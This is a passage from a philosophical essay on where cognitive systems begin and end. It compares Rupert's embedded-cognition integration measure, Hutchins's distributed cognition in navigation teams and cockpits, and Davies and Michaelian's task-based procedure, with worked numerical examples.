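Rupert instead favours embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends on things outside the organism but does not include them. Rupert compares this to studying Germany's invasion of Poland. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand the invasion, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

The first of two steps in Rupert's positive argument is that at least one cognitive system lies inside the skin. Psychologists have found stable patterns by testing individual people while varying the materials around them. Rupert lists research on how children come to understand false beliefs, patients who fail to notice one side of their surroundings, how people follow stories, and why repeated statements seem truer. He thinks these successes would be mysterious if individuals did not contain a fairly stable and coherent system.

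The second step is that we do not need to posit another cognitive system in addition to the organism's internal one. For example, a Scrabble player may shuffle the tiles on the rack to find words. Whether we say that the player and the tiles form an extended system or that the player merely uses the tiles, our account must include the player's internal system, the tiles, and the interaction between them. Calling the whole collection a further cognitive system explains nothing more.

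Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, and they too use Scrabble as an example. They think it is needlessly complicated to describe the player's choice of word as a long series of inputs and actions, when we could describe a single process of thought that includes moving the tiles. Clark and Chalmers want fewer steps in the explanation of an action, while Rupert wants fewer systems in the world. It is not obvious which kind of simplicity should count for more.

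Wilson and Clark parody the second step. Someone could claim that for any mental ability, a single neuron does the thinking and merely depends heavily on the rest of the brain. This hypothesis is more modest than the idea that the brain thinks, and it could be stretched to cover the same findings. We reject it because researchers have found that the smallest systems capable of cognition are larger than one neuron. Wilson and Clark think that research may show the same about systems larger than one brain. The parody shows that we cannot decide where a cognitive system ends by modesty alone. It is less damaging to Rupert's first step, because psychologists have had great success studying persons and none studying lone thinking neurons. In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark adds that the conservative view risks obscuring much that is valuable in cases where people and tools work closely together.

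Wilson and Clark quote another worry of Rupert's. If psychologists took temporary systems as their subject, they would have no more reason to follow a child, Sally, from the age of two to six than to study two-year-old Sally plus a ball she bounced one afternoon. Wilson and Clark answer that the more or less stable organism stays at the centre of each temporary system, so researchers can keep following Sally. That seems a good answer, and it shows how much their view depends on having an organism to start from.

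Rupert acknowledges that his argument is limited, because whatever makes the system inside the skin a single system might also be true of some larger arrangement. If so, consistency would require him to count that arrangement as a cognitive system too. He therefore needs to explain what holds the inner system together without mentioning the skin.

### Counting which parts work together

His answer is the conditional probability of co-contribution account. The idea is that intelligence is mainly flexibility, and that people are flexible because they have many mechanisms which can work together in different combinations. A mechanism belongs to the cognitive system if it regularly contributes alongside others to many forms of intelligent behaviour. Rupert makes this exact in seven steps:

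1. Take a subject at a given time and list the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any of the subject's intelligent behaviour. Form every set of two or more of them.
2. Split each set into two groups in every possible way. For each form of behaviour, find the probability that one group contributes, given that everything in the other group does.
3. Rank all these probabilities from high to low.
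4. Find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones, and keep only the entries above it.
5. Count how many of the remaining entries each mechanism appears in, and rank the mechanisms by that number.
6. Find the gap in this second ranking.
7. The mechanisms above the gap, and no others, make up the cognitive system.

Rupert illustrates the first steps with a person avoiding obstacles. Three of the mechanisms are visual: one detects edges, one works out distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, and one works out shape from shading. The fourth controls movement. Four mechanisms form six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four. Each pair gives two conditional probabilities, each set of three gives six, and the set of four gives fourteen, so the total is 12 + 24 + 14 = 50. (This is the count in the revised version of the paper, which corrects a mistake in the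 published one.)

The total for each form of behaviour grows quickly with the number of mechanisms. Each mechanism can be in the group whose contribution is being tested, in the group taken as given, or in neither, so n mechanisms have 3^n arrangements. Excluding those in which either group is empty leaves 3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1, which is 50 for four mechanisms and 57,002 for ten. In *Cognitive Systems, Predictive Processing, and the Self*, Rupert (2021) acknowledges that nobody will probably ever carry out the procedure. He intends it to describe what integration is, or at least to be a reliable sign of it.

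In his example, shape-from-shading is less likely to contribute given movement control than given edge detection, because someone can cross a familiar room in the dark, controlling their movement without shape-from-shading. It becomes more likely again given both movement control and edge detection, because the person must then be using their eyes.

A smaller example shows how the ranking treats a tool. Let A and B be mechanisms in someone's brain that both contribute to the same 90 tasks, and let C be a pocket calculator that contributes to 10 of those tasks. A contributes to all 10 of the calculator's tasks, so P(A|C) = 10/10 = 1. The calculator contributes to only 10 of A's 90 tasks, so P(C|A) = 10/90, or about 0.11. Treating all 90 tasks as one form of behaviour gives the following twelve probabilities.

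| Set | Entries equal to 1 | Entries of about 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A given B; B given A | none |
| A and C | A given C | C given A |
| B and C | B given C | C given B |
| A, B and C | A given B and C; B given A and C; A and B given C | C given A and B; A and C given B; B and C given A |

The gap falls between 0.11 and 1, so seven entries survive. Rupert counts a mechanism as appearing in an entry whichever side of "given" it is on. A and B each appear in six of the seven entries and the calculator appears in five, a difference too small to count as a significant gap. No entry in which the calculator's contribution is in question survives. The entries that take its contribution as given do survive, because the calculator never works without A and B, which makes their values high.

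The result changes if we sort the tasks into nine forms of behaviour with ten tasks each, where one form, arithmetic, consists of the ten tasks that use the calculator. Within arithmetic, A, B and the calculator always contribute together, so all twelve probabilities are 1 and each mechanism appears ten times. In each of the other eight forms, the calculator never contributes, so the only high probabilities are A given B and B given A. These add sixteen appearances each to A and B, for totals of 26 for A, 26 for B and 10 for the calculator. The calculator now falls below a clear gap in the totals.

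This agrees with Rupert's view of special-purpose tools. They do well for one form of behaviour and badly for the rest, so he expects most people's cognitive systems to stop at the skin. He allows that a phone could be part of its owner's cognitive system if it contributed to many forms of behaviour, in varying combinations with other mechanisms. But the tasks are the same in both versions of the invented case, so the calculator is excluded because of how the tasks are sorted into forms. Rupert starts from intuitive categories, such as language, mathematics and memory tasks, and expects science to revise them. Until it does, two researchers could agree about every instance of a person's behaviour and still draw the boundary in different places.

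The gaps raise a similar difficulty, because Rupert admits that either ranking might have several of them. One subject could then contain nested cognitive systems. In that case he would choose the most tightly integrated one, because the interesting claim about extended cognition is that causes of that central kind also exist outside the body.

### Modules, ageing brains and light

Critics have questioned whether the measure works even inside the head. According to Rupert, Clark objected that the mind might consist largely of modules, systems that process their own information in relative isolation. A measure of how closely parts collaborate might then count one mind as several separate systems. Rupert replies that the measure does not require the parts to affect one another. Pat and Terry, for example, may tend to give to the same charity without either influencing the other. Similarly,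 the mechanism that analyses speech and part of the visual system may nearly always contribute to conversation together, simply because people look at whoever they are talking to.

Felipe de Brigard objected that a measure based on how often mechanisms had worked together would fail to keep up with changes in the brain. As people age, they come to rely for some tasks more on areas nearer the front of the brain and less on areas at the back. Rupert answers that his account describes a person's whole cognitive system at a particular time and does not require the person always to use the same mechanisms for a task. Conditional probabilities also differ from frequencies. Rupert has been to two concerts by the band Yes and saw the singer Jon Anderson at both, so for him the probability of seeing Anderson at a Yes concert is 1, however rarely he goes to one.

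He then works through what happens when a mechanism falls out of use. If it used to contribute along with each of twelve others, and only pairs are counted, it starts with 24 high entries, two for each partner. After the change, its probability given any one of its partners falls towards zero, because they now work without it. The partners' probabilities given the old mechanism stay high, because whenever it contributed, so did they. It therefore keeps only 12 of its 24 high entries, which makes it much less likely to stay in the system.

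Rupert concedes that part of the objection still stands. A person's past may include too few instances of some combination, or the instances may be out of date. He therefore proposes asking what each mechanism would contribute if the person faced various tasks, whether or not they ever have. A mechanism that no longer works would contribute to none of them, so its 24 appearances would drop to zero. This deals with the ageing brain but makes tools harder to judge. Whether a phone would contribute to someone's behaviour depends on whether they have it with them in the imagined situations, and Rupert does not specify how far those situations may differ from the actual one.

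Colin Klein raised the problem of ambient light. Light contributes to nearly everything we do by sight, so it ought to score well on Rupert's measure, yet it is plainly not part of anyone's mind. Rupert excludes oxygen because it contributes to every bodily process and so makes no distinctive contribution to intelligent behaviour. He cannot say this about light, which does something for vision that it does not do for digestion. Instead he points out that a cognitive system consists of lasting mechanisms that contribute repeatedly, whereas each bit of light arrives once and is gone. By the same reasoning, passing data, such as a web page on its way from one program to another, would not be part of a cognitive system even if it were internal to one.

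### Whose behaviour needs explaining

Both views work best when we already know whose mind we are asking about. According to Wilson and Clark, the conditions on Otto's notebook are there to ensure that the abilities of the man and notebook together belong to a specific individual, Otto. The conditions require someone to rely on the record and accept what it contains, and we identify that person before we apply them.

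When Nell Wooden whispers a name to her husband, the name is her output. It is input to him as an organism, but if she is part of his extended memory, it is also internal to him. If he remembers dates for her in return, each of them has a memory that includes part of the other, and the names and dates belong to both memories. Clark and Chalmers can accept this, because nothing in their view prevents two extended people from overlapping. But they do not say when the couple would count as a third thinker. Clark's formula does not settle this either, because it describes a system centred on the organism, and the couple has two such centres.

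A person also differs from a notebook in often changing their mind. If Nell comes to believe, wrongly, that a certain man is called Brown, her husband apparently comes to believe it too, although he has heard nothing and may be in another city. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe information that someone had slipped into his notebook. That would rarely happen to a notebook, but a theory of shared memory has to answer the question because cases like Nell's are common.

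Where we start applying the conditions also affects where the boundary falls. Setting belief aside, suppose we start from program C in the three-program example. It always has B's summaries available and uses them without checking, so B seems to belong with C. If we start from A, which receives nothing from the other two, neither belongs with A.

Rupert's procedure starts with "a subject" in the 2019 paper and "an organism" in the 2021 paper. He had earlier set groups aside because he thought it better to begin with the clearest cases of minds, though he did not rule out that a group could have mental states. His argument from simplicity still applies to groups. Two pilots' internal systems, the instruments, and what the pilots say to each other together include everything in a supposed crew system, so there is no reason to add the crew as a further cognitive system unless it is integrated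 in the way one person is.

The measure can be applied only once we have decided whose behaviour is to be explained. If it is one pilot's, the co-pilot is in the same position as the calculator in the example with nine forms of behaviour. The co-pilot's mechanisms contribute to the pilot's flying and to little else that the pilot does, so they fall below the gap. If it is the crew's, all the behaviour to be explained takes place in the cockpit, so both pilots' mechanisms contribute throughout and are likely to be above the gap. Given Rupert's answer about modules, it would matter little whether the pilots interacted. Two proofreaders who have never met would score highly together if a publisher always sent them the same manuscripts and we took the publisher's output as the behaviour to be explained. Hutchins's own criterion puts the boundary where interaction becomes sharply less dense, so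 it would at least place the proofreaders in separate systems.

Rupert can prefer the pilot to the crew without relying on the skin as a boundary, because he requires the subject to have shown a reasonably wide range of intelligent behaviour, and says that otherwise "all bets are off". A crew that only flies aircraft may not qualify, while each of its members also cooks, argues and reads. But some groups do many things together. A household plans, remembers, bargains and looks after children, so it might qualify as a subject alongside its members. If so, Rupert's preference for the most tightly integrated system would probably favour the individual members. However, he adopted that preference to settle whether cognition extends beyond the body, and someone investigating why a household keeps forgetting to pay its bills may still need to study the household.

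## The view that the whole working group is the unit

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) starts with a job instead of a person and asks what gets it done. The job was finding the position of a US Navy ship. He had gone aboard to study how individuals think outside the laboratory, and he realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a team. As Hollan and colleagues later wrote, no single navigator's abilities determined the outcomes that mattered to the ship, which depended on how several navigators worked with one another and with their tools. Hutchins therefore moved the boundary of his unit of analysis beyond the individual and treated the navigation team as one computing system.

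He uses "computing" broadly, to mean creating representations, transforming them and passing them from one medium to another. A medium is anything that holds or carries a representation, such as a page, a telephone line or a person's memory. Because the definition applies both inside and outside the head, he can follow the same piece of information through both.

### One position fix

In open water, one person usually tracks the ship's position. Near land, a team of up to ten determines it, usually every three minutes, using bearings (the directions of known landmarks in degrees). Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, discuss the book alongside the sociologist Bruno Latour, and we can follow one bearing from the landmark to the chart in Bazerman's summary.

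| Representation | Medium | Who or what passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| A landmark in line with a mark on a scale of degrees | The alidade, a telescopic sight | The observer reads off the number and says it |
| Three spoken digits | The intercom | The circuit carries them to the recorder on the bridge |
| Three written digits | The bearing log | The recorder reads them aloud |
| Three spoken digits | The air on the bridge | The plotter hears them |
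| An angle | The hoey, a tool like a protractor | The plotter lays it on the chart |
| A pencil line | The chart | The plotter adds lines for two more bearings |
| A small triangle where the lines cross | The chart | The navigator reads off the ship's position |

Each person does a small part of the work. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, point out that a bearing may be only three digits on a scale to the observer, whereas the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. Two plotted lines would be enough to locate the ship. A third line forms a triangle with them, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle larger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong.

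Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they studied, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors. They could do this partly because sailors start by gathering bearings and later move on to jobs that process them, so whoever receives a faulty bearing has usually done the job that produced it. This arrangement helps to explain why the positions the teams plot are accurate, and we would miss it if we studied the sailors one at a time.

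The digits in the log, the angle on the hoey and the lines on the chart are outside every member's body but internal to the team. In the part of the book headed *Stepping Inside the Cognitive System*, Hutchins also counts communication among the members, charts and diagrams as internal. The landmark is external to the team, and the finished position is an output that goes to the officer directing the ship. Latour mentions that the records in the log also have a legal use if there is a lawsuit. Because a court may read the log, it is an output of the team as well as internal to it.

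### How the cockpit holds its speeds

An airliner has to slow down before landing, and at low speeds its wings lose lift unless the crew extends the slats and flaps, which enlarge the wings. The minimum safe speed depends on the slat and flap setting and the aircraft's weight. In his cockpit study, Hutchins describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 works out the minimum speed for each setting and keeps these speeds available during the descent.

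About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a panel, say 121,600 pounds, and finds the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128. The same pilot posts the card and reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot reads them back. Each pilot then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. When the needle nears the first bug, the flying pilot calls out the next wing setting, and the other pilot moves a handle to the label for that setting.

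On the final approach, an orange pointer on the dial marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the pilot knows the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Pilots discovered this use themselves. The engineers had chosen the width to make the pointer easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale. If the speed drifts further, the pilot who is not flying says so, so that the flying pilot can keep looking at other things.

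Hutchins calls this process the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a representation inside the cockpit, saves it and later uses it to organise what they do. He denies that the bugs improve the pilots' memories. With the bugs, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is near a marker, instead of remembering a number, reading the scale and comparing the two.

Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, makes the same point about calculating a ship's speed. If the ship covers 1,500 yards in three minutes, an experienced navigator sees at once that it is making 15 knots, because the speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards covered in three minutes. For 4,000 yards in seven minutes, the navigator can lay a straight edge across three printed scales and read the answer, about 17 knots, from the third. This replaces algebra with lining things up, which people do more reliably.

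The cockpit study is deliberately stylised. Hutchins had observed crews on more than 100 flights, but he takes the steps he describes from an airline's manual. The study is therefore better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how often it fails, though he reports that he never saw a crew fail to work out and set the approach speeds.

A researcher who takes the cockpit as the unit can look at the card and the bugs and listen to the pilots read out the speeds, whereas a psychologist who studies one person's memory has to infer what it contains. The pilots' own memories remain hidden, and Hutchins says we cannot know from watching how good they are or how long they last. Using the dial also depends on those memories, since a bug at 177 knots is useless to a pilot who has forgotten which wing setting goes with it.

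Psychologists who observe the whole group therefore learn what to look for in individuals, though they still have to study the individuals. Once we know how the crew uses the bugs, we know that a pilot has to remember what each bug means but not the number. This may be the best argument for the wider unit, because it should persuade even someone who only wants to understand individual pilots.

This view also has some practical evidence. Hollan and colleagues report that when manufacturers replaced the round speed indicator with a digital tape, they unintentionally removed features that pilots relied on. They blame the mistake on designers who had not studied how pilots used the instrument. Pilots rarely think of the speed as a number and mostly judge it from the needle's position. Boeing's 737-700 went back to a copy of the old dial, shown on a screen.

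### Where the traffic thins out

These studies make a good case for looking beyond one person, but they do not show where the larger system ends. *Cognition in the Wild*, in a passage Blomberg quotes, places the boundary at "steep gradients in the density of interaction among media", where a lot of interaction gives way to little. This boundary can move as the work proceeds. While an observer is lining up a landmark, the system includes the observer and the scale in the sight, but a moment later the task and the system have both changed.

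An invented example shows what the criterion requires. Suppose a ship's team consists of an observer, a recorder, a plotter and a navigator. For one hour, the observer takes three bearings every three minutes, 60 in all, and reports each to the recorder, who passes it to the plotter. During that hour the navigator has three conversations with the recorder and three with the plotter. Each report of a bearing takes five words, and each conversation takes 100. The ship then spends 23 hours in open water, where the plotter works alone and reports to the navigator ten times an hour. The observer never speaks to the plotter or the navigator.

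| What we count | Observer and recorder | Recorder and plotter | Recorder and navigator | Plotter and navigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the hour near land | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Words in the hour near land | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Messages in the whole day | 60 | 60 | 3 | 233 |

(The table counts each conversation or report as one message.)

One way to measure the gradient is to divide the average traffic per pair inside a grouping by the average per pair across its boundary. In the hour near land, the observer, recorder and plotter exchange 120 messages among their three pairs, an average of 40 per pair. The three pairs linking them to the navigator exchange six, an average of 2. The ratio is 20, and no other grouping has a ratio above 4, so by this measure the navigator is outside the system.

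If we count words instead, the ratio for those three members falls to 1, so there is no gradient. The steepest gradient, with a ratio of 3, is now around the recorder, plotter and navigator, and the observer is outside. If we count messages over the whole day, the steepest gradient is around the plotter and navigator, with a ratio of about 15.

Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, accepts that the boundary depends on the scale of the system under study and may shift during an activity. So the boundary's movement is not an objection by itself. Each row of the table describes a real pattern of traffic. Its numbers determine the boundary once we choose that row, but we need some other reason for choosing it.

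Blomberg raises a more serious difficulty. He compares the criterion to one from the philosopher John Haugeland, under which the parts of a single component exchange a lot of information in ill-defined ways, while separate components exchange little, through well-defined interfaces. The telephone circuit between the observers and the bridge is such an interface, yet it connects two parts of the same team.

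The problem gets worse when the information is measured in bits. A bearing in whole degrees is one of 360 possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. Sixty bearings in an hour carry about 510 bits, and far more than that passes from an observer's eyes to the brain in one second. If density means quantity of information, the steepest gradient is around each sailor, which is roughly where Dror and Harnad put the boundary. Hutchins's own 2001 article is consistent with this, since it suggests looking for the origins of symbols where little information gets through, "at the boundaries of our various units of analysis". The three spoken digits are symbols that pass through a narrow channel between two people.

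Hutchins could answer that boundaries are nested. In 2013 he discussed the hypothesis that intelligent systems at every scale have densely connected regions with sparser connections between them. A sailor would then be one region and the team a larger one. This is plausible, but density then gives no reason to choose the team over the sailor as the unit. Density may not even mark an outer boundary for every team, since Blomberg suspects that the navigation team's limited contact with the sea around it is a special feature of that case.

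The anthropologist Gregory Bateson proposed that a system's boundary should not cut information pathways in ways that leave things unexplained. The mailing-list post *Bateson on thinking relatively* reproduces his example of a man cutting a tree with an axe. The man sees the cut already in the tree, which affects how his muscles move and how the axe flies, and the axe then changes the cut. Bateson says we have to follow this whole circuit, including the tree, to explain the strokes.

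Hutchins (2001) takes Bateson's rule to mean that boundaries usually belong where traffic is low, but the rule and the density of traffic can point to different boundaries. The intercom carries little information, yet without it we could not explain why the line on the chart is where it is, so under Bateson's rule it belongs inside the system. If the sailors also used it to gossip about shore leave, traffic would increase without helping to explain the line's position. Bateson's rule is therefore a better reason than traffic density for treating the whole team as the unit.

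This view sets no obvious limit on what the unit includes, however. Latour complains that Hutchins treats the comparison between the chart and the world as direct, although engineers and cartographers had placed the landmarks in the world with the map in mind. What counts as unexplained depends on the question, so explaining why the team's positions are accurate may require including the cartographers, but explaining how the team produced one position probably does not.

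### From a crew to a queue

By 2013 Hutchins was presenting distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition. On this view, any cognitive process, even one inside a single brain, can be studied as the result of interactions among parts. The interesting questions are what the parts are and how cognition arises from their interactions, and no longer whether a given process is distributed. Hutchins says that no experiment could prove or disprove this perspective, because it makes no empirical claims. Extended cognition, by contrast, is a hypothesis about particular cases that investigators can test.

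He also proposes studying something larger than a crew and its tools, the network of practices in which such arrangements form. He calls this network a cultural ecosystem. In his example, people queuing at a counter keep a public record of their order of arrival, so nobody has to remember the whole order. When someone leaves, the record of that person goes too. But the line works as a record only because people know how to form one, the counter marks where it starts, and people see a row of bodies as a queue. Airports encourage this with ropes, painted lines and signs.

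The boundary of a custom such as queueing is hard to draw even in principle. We could list the members of a navigation team, but queueing does not belong to the people in any particular line. Hutchins still holds that the relative density of information flow determines where boundaries and centres lie, and that some systems have several centres or none. He allows that at the scale of a person using tools, the brain may properly be considered the centre and the skin an important boundary. But a perspective that applies equally to a brain, a crew and a custom cannot be a reason to choose the crew as the unit. To make that choice, we need to know which of them explains what we want to explain.

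### A unit that need not be a thinker

A researcher can choose the crew as the unit of analysis without holding that the crew thinks. Blomberg separates several claims that Hutchins makes together. One is that a group with its equipment is a computing system that cognitive science should study. Others are extended cognition and the claim that the group has a form of agency. A crew is obviously an agent in the thin sense that a program is, but Blomberg means the stronger claim that the group itself perceives, remembers and reasons.

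Hutchins accepts the stronger claim, at least sometimes. As Blomberg documents, he attributes perception, memory, self-reflection and confirmation bias to the navigation team, and denies that these are metaphors. He argues that such groups literally compute by manipulating symbols, and that psychologists applied this idea of computation to the individual mind as a metaphor. He and Hollan also hold that an institution can have goals its members need not share.

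Giere's view of the team as a cognitive system commits him to much less. According to Blomberg, Giere treats "cognition" as mainly a specialists' word, which specialists are free to define so that it covers the team, but he would not apply the everyday words "believe" and "remember" to the team. He counts only the humans in the system as agents. On this view, the cockpit remembers its speeds only figuratively, though everything Hutchins reports about the cards and bugs can still be true.

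Blomberg does not object in principle to redefining the word, but he asks why cognitive science should study crews when the social sciences already do. He thinks the density criterion gives no good answer. Pointing out that people and their tools depend heavily on a wider environment does not help either, because anything that interacts densely with them would already be part of the extended system. A better answer would be that the crew is an agent, since its computations could then count as its own cognition, but he leaves open whether any crew is an agent.

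He tentatively suggests looking for computations that use representations which are not representations for any individual member. Hutchins's main examples seem to fit this description poorly, because somebody reads every bearing and looks at every speed bug. The order of a long queue may come closer, since each person may know only who is in front of them.

Critics can object that calling the whole group a cognitive system is merely a convenient description. Mark Perry treats distributed cognition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a true description of what happens in them. According to Blomberg, Adams and Aizawa accept that such systems compute but deny that they think. Rupert's argument from simplicity also counts against treating the crew as a cognitive system. He also argues that a group with a mind would need mental representations, and that the signs its members exchange are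 only conventional.

The best reply is that an explanation which includes the members, their messages and their instruments already takes the whole as its unit. The critic has declined to call that unit cognitive but has not found a smaller one that explains as much. Suppose two equally trained pilots replace the crew after the speed bugs are set. The new pilots have never worked out the speeds, yet the cockpit still holds them. If someone removes the card and the bugs instead, the original pilots must rely on memories that are easier to disrupt, although nothing in their heads has changed. These differences do not depend on which description anyone finds convenient. Hutchins adds that a complete theory of individual memory would explain why a cockpit needs so many aids outside the pilots, but not how the cockpit's memory works.

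The reply does not show that the cockpit knows its speeds as a pilot might, though many purposes do not require this. Blomberg sees no problem in treating the whole as the unit when the aim is to understand a workplace and decide what equipment would help, since the designer mainly needs to know where the information goes.

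## The view that the task fixes the boundary

Davies and Michaelian (2016), in *Identifying and individuating cognitive systems*, identify every cognitive system by starting from its task. On their view, a process is cognitive if it carries out a cognitive task, and the system is whatever carries out the process. A designer who traces information through a cockpit has likewise already assumed that the crew has a task, such as landing at a safe speed. Davies and Michaelian object that extended cognition starts with a person and then asks what else belongs to the system, which gives the person credit for whatever the tools do. If we start from the task, we can look for the system's boundary without first deciding whose mind it is.

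### From a task to a system

Their proposal amounts to a procedure:

1. Choose an input and an output, both of them information, such that getting from one to the other is a cognitive task. For example, someone hears "What's your name?" and replies with a name.
2. Find something that helps to secure this relation. Here it is the person who answers. If a robot steers around an obstacle, it is the robot, whose sensors take in the input and whose motors produce the output.
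3. Add everything that information flows to or from, provided that it generates, stores, manipulates or transmits representations relevant to the task.

Davies and Michaelian do not define a cognitive task, but they think we can usually agree that planning is one and digestion is not. Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, had already suggested a rough test, by which a task is cognitive if we would call it cognition when a single mind did all of it. Multiplying 372 by 821 passes this test, even though Magnus needs pencil and paper to do it.

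Whether Otto and his notebook form one system depends on what he is doing. The notebook is part of the system when he looks up the museum's address, but not when he holds it while watching a film, because it does nothing to help him understand the film. This also weakens the objection about cognitive bloat. A directory operator belongs to a system with Otto only while they are on the phone, and since Davies and Michaelian make no claim about where beliefs are, their view does not imply that Otto believes everyone's number.

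The requirement that information flow excludes some other unwanted members. Suppose someone is doing long division on paper while the answer is on a whiteboard in a locked room next door. The whiteboard stores a relevant representation, but it is not part of the system because no information passes between it and the person. For the same reason, people in distant places who are doing the same sudoku at the same time do not form a system.

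But if two of the sudoku solvers exchange a single digit by text message, the procedure counts them as one system, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one message. The procedure does not measure how much each part contributes, so a solver who supplies one digit belongs to the system as fully as one who supplies the other fifty.

Davies and Michaelian also say that a good account must not create a new system every time someone uses an external resource for a cognitive task. Their own account comes close to doing this. It excludes a reading lamp, because the lamp handles no representations, but it includes pencil and paper, calculators and web pages whenever anyone uses them for such a task. They accept that there will be many short-lived systems, but reply that they at least have a principle for telling which things belong to a system. That is a fair reply to the charge that anything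 could count as part of a system, though it does little to reduce the number of systems.

### Blood vessels and the letter D

Their main example comes from a biomedical engineering laboratory, one of several that Davies helped to study over two years. Students there use glass rods to grow the kind of cells that line blood vessels. This produces tubes about an inch long, which the students cut into rectangles called constructs. A device called a flow loop runs liquid cell food over a construct to imitate flowing blood. One researcher, called A10 in the study, wants to find out what this does to the cells. A10 tags them with a fluorescent marker and puts the construct under a confocal microscope, which produces a picture on a screen. From the picture A10 gets a rough idea of what has happened, and the microscope's software then helps measure the angle at which the cells lie.

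The construct stands for a blood vessel and keeps the effects of the flow until someone examines it. A psychologist who confines cognition to the brain would call it an external store. Davies and Michaelian count it, along with A10, the microscope and the software, as internal to the system that carries out the experiment.

They compare this with the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's theory of mental imagery. You may know what a capital D looks like without ever having noticed the shape of the white space inside it. To find out, you picture the letter and inspect the picture.

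| | Picturing a letter | Examining the cells |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has stored | A description of the letter in memory | The construct after the flow loop |
| What turns it into an image | The brain's visualising process | The microscope |
| The image | A pattern of activity in visual areas of the brain | A picture on a screen |
| What extracts a fact from the image | The brain's system for perceiving shape | The researcher's eyesight and the software |
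| The result | The white space is a half-circle | The cells lie at a certain angle |

In both cases, the system converts a representation into a form that makes a fact easier to extract. Kosslyn's theory is controversial, as Davies and Michaelian acknowledge, and a similar sequence of steps would not prove that the laboratory thinks. They use the comparison mainly to show that one procedure works at different scales. It can identify a few regions of one brain as a system, with the other regions as its environment, just as easily as it can identify a person and a microscope as a system.

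They also argue that an account centred on the researcher distorts what happens, because A10 takes no part in the microscope's conversions and does not know about them. They call it "grossly unfair to the software" to put the human at the centre of a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that is practically impossible without a computer. Fairness to software is a weak reason for moving a boundary. A better reason is that most of the steps to be explained take place in the machine. The machine can be part of the system without being an agent in the everyday sense. Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, holds that only the humans are agents, both in a navigation team and in the system of the Hubble Space Telescope and its scientists.

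The construct's place is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on how the task is described, even when nothing in the laboratory changes. If the task is to find out how blood flow affects the lining of a vessel, the construct stands in for something else and so counts as a representation, but if the task is to measure the angle of these particular cells, the construct is the thing measured and is as external to the system as the landmark is to Hutchins's navigation team.

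### Six systems out of seven

We can apply the procedure to the three programs and the web page that A passes to B. Suppose a user has just asked about this morning's news, and C is waiting for a summary. If the task is to answer the question, we start with C, which receives the question and produces the answer. B sends C a summary and A sends B the page, so the system is ABC and the page is internal to it. If the task is to summarise a given page, the system is B alone, and the same page at the same moment is an input.

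Other tasks give other systems:

| Task | System | The web page is |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page at a given address | A | an output |
| Summarise a given page | B | an input |
| Answer a question from given summaries | C | none of these |
| Turn an address into a summary | A and B | internal |
| Answer a question from given pages | B and C | an input |
| Answer the user's question | A, B and C | internal |

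The grouping AC is missing because any task that involves both A and C also involves B. The procedure therefore rules out AC whatever task we choose, which counts against the claim that the choice of system is arbitrary.

The table assumes that a system stops at the input and output named in the task, a rule that Davies and Michaelian do not state. When the task is to summarise a given page, A also transmits a relevant representation to B. Taken literally, the last step of the procedure therefore adds A to the system, and the page is no longer an input. With the rule, the system is B alone. Davies and Michaelian seem to rely on a rule like this. In one of their examples, a person's visual system and hippocampus together store memories of what is on a computer screen. They treat the screen as the system's environment, even though it supplies the representations.

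### How far upstream

Information travels one way in the three-program example, from A to B to C, and in the laboratory, from the construct to the microscope. Some philosophers would say that one-way flow is not enough to make the parts one system. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, looks instead to feedback loops, in which each part continually affects the other. If we required such loops, no two of the three programs would form a system, and the construct would be outside the laboratory's system.

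Davies and Michaelian accept one-way flow because they think we could not otherwise fully explain the way many tasks get done. But an explanation can mention things outside what it explains, as Rupert's historian does with the German economy. So even if a full explanation requires us to study the construct, the construct may not be part of the system.

Allowing one-way flow may also include too much in the system. The text of the web page reached C through a server, A and B. Its writer generated a representation relevant to the user's question and is connected to C, so the procedure seems to include the writer, who may have died years ago. It would similarly include the surveyors whose work went into every chart that a navigator uses. Stopping at the input would not exclude the writer, because the input to this task is the question, not the page.

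One possible repair is to count only what happens after the input arrives and before the output is produced. Storing something counts as contributing during that time, so Otto's notebook and the navigator's chart stay in the system, while authors and surveyors drop out. This would suit Davies and Michaelian, who think of cognition as a process that unfolds over time. Sensors working at the time also stay in. If a program answers a question about the weather by taking readings from a thousand stations, all thousand belong to the system for a few seconds. That system is large, but much less odd than one with dead members, since a fault at one of the stations could still change the answer.

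The repair has a drawback. Suppose A had fetched the page and B had summarised it the night before. Only C and the stored summary would belong to the system that answers the question, and the transfer of the page from A to B would not be internal to it, even though the user would get the same answer. An engineer looking for the source of a mistake in that answer would want to include A and B in either case, and would have to describe a longer task, such as keeping users informed from one day to the next.

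### Who chooses the task

Davies and Michaelian notice that their view might only move the problem from systems to tasks. They answer that we need to identify a task but not say exactly where it begins and ends. The task points us towards a system, and the flow of information then determines what the system includes.

The task determines which representations are relevant, and so which belong to the system. If Otto's task is to recall the museum's address, it is complete once he has read the entry in his notebook. If it is to get to the museum, the system also includes the street signs and anyone he asks for directions. The boundary is vague when the task is, as with "finding the museum", which could mean either.

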